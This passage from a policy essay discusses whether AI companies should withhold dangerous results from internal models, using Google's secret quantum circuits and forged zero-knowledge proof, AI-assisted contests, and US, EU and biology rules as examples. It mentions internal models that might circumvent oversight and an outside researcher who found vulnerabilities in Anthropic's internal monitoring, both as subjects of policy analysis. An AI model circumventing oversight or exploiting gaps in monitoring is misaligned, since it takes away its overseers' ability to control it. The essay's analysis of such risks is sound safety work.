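Within three weeks, Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's checking program and used them to forge a proof of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. One bug let some gates run without being counted. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims stand. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove the need for trust, because readers have to trust the software that produces and checks the proof instead of trusting experts.

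The secret lasted two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a full design that uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains how this happened. Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, had found the improvement about a year earlier and wanted to publish it, but met resistance. The proof was a compromise, and the team didn't expect the secret to last the year. Four months before announcing the improvement, they had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained how to multiply numbers using fewer qubits. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, so anyone who read both papers could work out the main idea. A reviewer who examined only the new paper would have missed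 this.

A public contest then beat Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people with AI agents competed to design a circuit with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. Each entry had to pass an automatic test, and everyone could build on the successful ones. By 26 July, the best score was 86.1% below the starting point and slightly less than half of Google's.

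| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version with fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Google, version with fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Forged proof, April | 1,164 | 0 |
| Contest's best score, 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest design adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The contest problem was somewhat easier because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points. The adapted design removes that advantage and still has lower resource counts than either of Google's circuits. Long and colleagues caution that the comparison is only approximate, because resources are counted differently across the designs.

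Gidney says the contest was a direct consequence of Google's paper, and his first objection to zero-knowledge proofs is that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. He also argues that merely knowing a solution exists can help someone find it, and that criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concludes, "We should just publish openly." Google, by contrast, urges other research teams in its official announcement to copy its approach.

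Gidney's argument is the stronger one for quantum circuits. Withholding the circuits gained two months against an attack that needs a machine nobody has. An unreleased model's result could stay secret for longer if it didn't build on the company's earlier papers. But the contest suggests that public AI agents can now help outsiders catch up quickly once they know what to look for.

Zero-knowledge proofs also work only for claims that a program can check. A company could probably prove that it has an exploit by running the exploit on a simulated computer. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers have already demonstrated this on known software flaws. The company couldn't use the same method to prove that a virus design works, because someone would have to make the virus to test it.

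### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. Its broad definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. But its assessment process covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. A paper that OpenAI publishes in good faith, based on an internal model's research, seems to fall outside that process. The framework's sections on assessing and reducing risk contain no rule for reviewing research results before publication.

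OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, and in August it was rewriting its safety rules, so its current policy may differ.

Anthropic's timetable for disclosing software flaws applies whether or not the model that found them is on sale. That timetable and the company's advance sharing of its cryptography results are sensible precautions, but they don't provide a general rule for deciding which biological designs or training methods to publish.

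### Laws on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require a developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Developers must also report on that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

This wording could cover harm from a published result, since the company got the result by using its model internally. But the text gives only one example, a model that circumvents oversight. Delaney and colleagues also point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan, although the company must follow the plan it writes. So a company could probably comply without reviewing its papers. If it promised to review them, that promise would be enforceable.

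The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering successor models. Companies that sign it must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This could help the Office discover that a released model had an unreleased teacher. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. Describing how a company used the teacher is also much less informative than testing what the successor learned from it.

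Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models, and sets out arguments on both sides. Article 2(1)(c), one of two provisions he discusses that mention outputs, applies the Act where "output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". An American company might therefore come under the Act if a German firm used output from the company's internal model.

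Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if they were built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model built only to search for enzymes might qualify, but a general model that also writes a company's product code probably wouldn't. Both provisions help decide which systems the Act covers, but neither requires anyone to check a paper for misuse before publishing it.

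Charnock and colleagues also cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) as arguing that policymakers can't assess the risks because they know too little about how companies use internal models. Kwon and Casper propose regular reports on internal models, as well as incident reports. These would help with leaks like PowerCool, where OpenAI took more than two months to publicly disclose where the idea came from. They would help less with deliberate publication, which nobody would normally report as an incident.

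### Biology policy and export controls

Biology has stricter rules, but they depend mostly on who pays for the research. On 20 July 2026, the White House approved a new policy on high-risk life sciences research, which replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research (research that can serve both good and harmful ends), according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a biological agent more harmful in certain ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment. It also adds review and reporting requirements for life sciences research generally, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

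Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life-sciences funding must assess all their proposed and ongoing work in the field, including some that other funders pay for. If they break the rules, they can lose funding for up to five years. These rules would mostly not apply to an AI company that pays for its own laboratory and takes no federal money for biology.

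The policy is also lenient on AI design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects. Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, a newsletter post hostile to the policy, quotes it as allowing purely computational work to "design novel forms of biological agents". If an unreleased model designed a dangerous virus, the ban would apply, if at all, only when someone with federal funding tried to make the virus.

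Still, one feature of the biology policy is useful for AI companies. Review starts before the experiment, and a company could likewise decide beforehand which questions to put to its unreleased model. If it never asks for an attack on a cipher that people rely on, it is much less likely to have one to hide, though it also won't learn that the cipher is weak.

US export controls do even less to restrict publication. With some exceptions, the Export Administration Regulations don't apply to unclassified information freely available to the public. A company might need a licence to send a sensitive technical file to one foreign colleague, but it could usually publish the same file without one. The exemption protects ordinary science, and narrowing it for AI would affect many harmless papers.

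### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Trail of Bits caught the bugs in Google's proof only because Google had published its checking program. Nobody outside Google can check the unpublished circuits for errors. If OpenAI had kept its three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts private, their errors might have gone unnoticed, and later work might have relied on the flawed results.

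Secrecy can also delay defenders. Long and colleagues cite a NIST draft that proposes phasing out some older public-key methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. If a company found an attack that needed far fewer resources and kept it secret, governments would go on planning around dates that were too late. Publishing what resources the attack needs but not how it works, as Google did, avoids most of this problem.

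A company may withhold safety research for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the work DeepMind reportedly held back included findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Customers and other researchers could have used that information. If a company can cite misuse whenever it wants to keep a paper private, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is being cautious or protecting its own interests.

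Withholding results also gives a developer power over everyone else. A developer with thousands of unpublished flaws, proofs and training methods would know things that governments and competitors didn't, and its staff could misuse them. It would also be an attractive target for thieves, as Gidney's third objection implies.

Withholding a finding can do a lot of harm in cryptography and software, where many people could act on a warning. It does less harm when the finding is a virus design with no vaccine or treatment, so companies should be more willing to withhold biological details than details of a weakness in a cipher.

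### Reviewing results at machine speed

AGMAI, the mathematicians' group, advises publishing quickly and including the prompts and a summary of the reasoning. Security review conflicts with this advice, because a reviewer would want more time and might cut the prompts and the summary.

In practice, the two sides would disagree about very few results. A company could sort results by subject and publish most pure mathematics the way AGMAI asks, though a cryptographer should look at the number theory first. Work on ciphers in use, software flaws, pathogens or toxins would go through a slower review.

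Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of their internal use and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The same arrangement could cover withheld research. An auditor could see the full list of withheld results and judge whether the reasons for withholding them were genuine, while the public would see only the number of results in each field.

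Reviewing results for danger is manageable at the current scale. Checking whether a result could be dangerous usually takes much less time than checking whether it is correct. If each of the 372 families in OpenAI's mathematics release took a specialist an hour, one person could review them all in about nine working weeks, and a team of five in about two. Twenty times as many results would take one person nearly four years. Finishing in a month would require over 40 specialists, and some fields don't have that many people to spare.

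Automatic checks can help with part of this. The quantum contest had promoted more than 400 improved circuits by late July, and a program checked each one. But confirming that a circuit works doesn't establish whether publishing it is wise.

Companies will probably use AI models to sort results as well, and for a large release they may have no alternative. A model could compare each result with the company's earlier papers, which might have detected the clue that gave away Google's circuits. It could also miss a new kind of danger, especially if it were weaker than the model that produced the result. A model that sorted its own results might repeat its own mistakes. People should at least check a random sample of the results that the model approves and every result in the most dangerous subjects.

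Outsiders could test publication review without reading every result. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders could similarly submit a few results that look dangerous but aren't, and count how many the reviewers catch. For borderline results, companies could borrow from the US biology policy, under which potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects go to an independent review body.

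If reviewers still can't keep up, the company can publish more slowly. That is safer than skipping the review, but the unpublished results would pile up, and the company would have to protect them as carefully as it protects the model.
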